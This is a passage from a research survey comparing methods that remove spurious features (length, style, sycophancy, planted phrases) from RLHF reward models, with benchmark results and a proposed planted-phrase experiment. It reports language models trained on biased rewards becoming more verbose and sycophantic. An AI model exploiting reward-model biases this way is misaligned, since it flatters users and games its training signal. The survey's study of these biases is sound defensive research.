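| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

The gains exceeded those from the stronger of two retraining methods, which improved accuracy by 4.2 to 4.8 points. However, higher accuracy on the first two benchmarks could reflect either a correction or an over-correction. In every RM-Bench-Hard pair, the better response has the plainer style. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred a response that was clearly shorter and had no more formatting than the other, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

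The tests on trained language models are therefore more informative. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in building the edits, judged responses from two small language models. When the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on the original scores, its average response grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited scores it grew only to 285 words, and its quality rating was higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was almost the same with either set of scores, but the edited scores made its responses less verbose and less sycophantic.

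### Methods that don't measure the attribute

Some methods try to find the spurious part of a response without attribute labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* computes the score from one part of the hidden state and uses an adversary to remove information about preferences from the other part.

The new assumption is that preference labels can separate useful features from spurious ones. This is difficult with a planted phrase that helps predict the labels. The adversary would push such a phrase out of the part that the score ignores. In the part that determines the score, the only pressure against the phrase is a limit on how much information that part can hold.

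The factored model still did well when the experimenters added a fixed opening phrase to responses. In training, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, and at test time they added it to both with equal probability. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar kinds of data fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 for the factored model. The training method had no information about the phrase, so this is a fairer test than one that reuses the training labels. But the experimenters again built in overlap, and ignoring a fixed opening line is probably easier than ignoring warmth spread through a whole response.

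Ng and colleagues offer guarantees both with and without a measured attribute. When the attribute is measured, their method learns to reconstruct the text from hidden features and trains the reward model only on those independent of the attribute. The proof assumes that the hidden features fully determine the text and can be recovered from it, and that changing the attribute changes the distribution of the spurious features enough to identify them. The method also treats any feature associated with the attribute as spurious, so if more formal writers also produced better content, it would discard features that reflect the better content.

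Without a measured attribute, the guarantee relies on differences between raters. Every rater must respond to all the useful features, and no spurious feature may influence every rater. If all the raters like warmth, the method will treat warmth as part of quality. The text experiments tested only the version with a measured attribute, and the experimenters knew that attribute's value.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, replace the attribute with a measure of relevance. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. They use four responses to each prompt so that the decoder learns what the responses have in common instead of one writer's style. If the reconstruction is poor, they infer that the response doesn't address what the user wanted, and they use the reconstruction error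 to adjust reward model training.

The method assumes that style is independent of the prompt and its purpose. That assumption is doubtful for the legal questions that attract formal answers, and Lu and colleagues found a clear exception in safety data. A correct refusal can look less relevant to the prompt than a dangerous answer, so they switch the adjustment off when the chosen response looks much less relevant than the rejected one. Sycophancy could be another exception, since a response that repeats a user's mistaken claim may make the prompt easier to reconstruct.

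The decoder preferred an original response to a restyled version 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses, so it can supplement preference labels but not replace them. Adding the decoder to training raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. This is a useful general improvement, but it doesn't show which bias the method reduced.

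### Methods that use rules and text counts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, still measure attributes by counting characters, calculating vocabulary diversity and asking GPT-4o to score qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. If a GPT-4o request fails, a simpler rule supplies the score, so the measurement error can differ between responses.

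PRISM penalises the correlation between the reward and each measured feature, and gives slightly more weight to pairs whose two responses have similar features. At its strongest setting, the extra weight is about 5% when the reward model scores both responses equally.

PRISM's theory treats shortcuts as a mathematical group of transformations, so every change must be reversible. Shortening a lengthened response should restore the original, but real rewrites often keep some of the added content. PRISM also assumes that the features it measures are spurious. Its GPT-4o scores include helpfulness, which is close to quality, and if the penalty covers all the scores, it will train the reward model away from tracking helpfulness.

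PRISM reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the next best method. On another benchmark, the scores it assigned to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. The RewardBench accuracy is independent evidence of general quality. The low correlations are weaker evidence of debiasing, because PRISM was trained against similar measurements. A score can also depend on an attribute even when their linear correlation is zero.

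*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses a method, CIRM, that doesn't require retraining. CIRM counts surface features such as characters, exclamation marks and bold text, then finds neurons whose activity correlates with the counts. When the reward model scores a response, CIRM fixes those neurons at their median values. This is meant to measure what the response would score if its style were held constant. It works only if the selected neurons carry style and little else, and if the remaining neurons don't carry the same style information, but a correlation can't establish either condition.

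CIRM's effects on accuracy were small. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter response was better, CIRM raised one reward model's accuracy from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. The penalty lowered accuracy on other pairs. CIRM avoided those losses, perhaps partly because its effects were so small. In several cases, CIRM improved the language models trained on the resulting preferences. With one reward model, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, though its responses didn't become shorter.

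### What each test put at risk

The methods differ in which assumptions they make, and the tests differ in whether those assumptions could have failed:

| Method and test | How the attribute is measured | Where overlap comes from | Assumption about confounding | Test measure independent of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, phrase | Known exactly | Planted in both chosen and rejected responses | Phrase depends only on the label | No, same phrase |
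| Wang and colleagues, reviews | Existing concept labels | One right and one wrong answer per review, but no praise without the concept | Concept is unrelated to how clear the sentiment is | Partly: accuracy yes, bias no |
| Wang and colleagues, length | Exact count, in bins | Natural variation | Length and useful content have no common cause | Partly: win rate yes, length no |
| Wang and colleagues, discrimination | Word lists | Natural variation | Demographic terms and useful content have no common cause | Yes, separate questions |
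| Liu and colleagues | Text measurements and rewrites | Natural variation | Quality doesn't vary with the attribute | Yes, human votes and a separate judge |
| Factored representation | Not measured | Planted phrase | Labels separate useful from spurious features | Yes, phrase unknown to the method |
| Ng and colleagues | Known exactly | Planted phrase; none between concept and sentiment | Useful features are independent of the attribute | Partly: new proportions, same attribute |
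| Ye and colleagues | Rules and GPT-4o scores | Natural variation | Changing a shortcut leaves quality alone | Partly: accuracy yes, correlations probably not |
| CIRM | Text counts | Natural variation | Selected neurons carry only style | Partly: win rate yes, style subsets no |
| Lu and colleagues | Not measured; prompt reconstruction instead | Several responses per prompt | Style is independent of the prompt | Yes, restyled responses and a benchmark |

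Some experiments have tested overlap and confounding directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar deliberately varied both, though without a causal penalty, and Veitch and colleagues compared matching and mismatched penalties on text classifiers. Measurement error has been studied less, and none of the experiments in the table deliberately varied a classifier's error rate to measure how much bias returned.

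Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of measurement error when they removed the text measurements from BiasReducer's training. The average correlation between the coordinates and the attributes fell from 0.55 to 0.17, and the average gains on the three benchmarks fell from 8.3 to 7.1 points, from 18.0 to 13.7, and from 6.9 to 2.8. Worse measurement made the correction less effective overall, but two of the five reward models each improved more on two of the benchmarks without the text measurements. The experiment also didn't control which responses the method measured wrongly, which matters more than the overall error rate.

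A planted phrase would make the missing experiment easy to run, because the experimenters know every true label. They could begin by flipping 20% of the attribute labels at random. If the phrase appears in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, the gap that the conditional penalty measures should shrink to 44% of its true size, and a larger $\lambda$ should offset much of that reduction.

They could then plant two phrases, such as "Yes, you are right." and "That's correct.", but label only the first. If the earlier analysis is right, the penalty will approach zero while the reward model keeps its bonus for the second phrase, and a larger $\lambda$ won't help. A third version would put most of the false labels on well-written responses to test whether the penalty starts to lower the reward for good writing. In each version, they would need to count both phrases in the trained language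 model's responses and check whether its answers are still correct.
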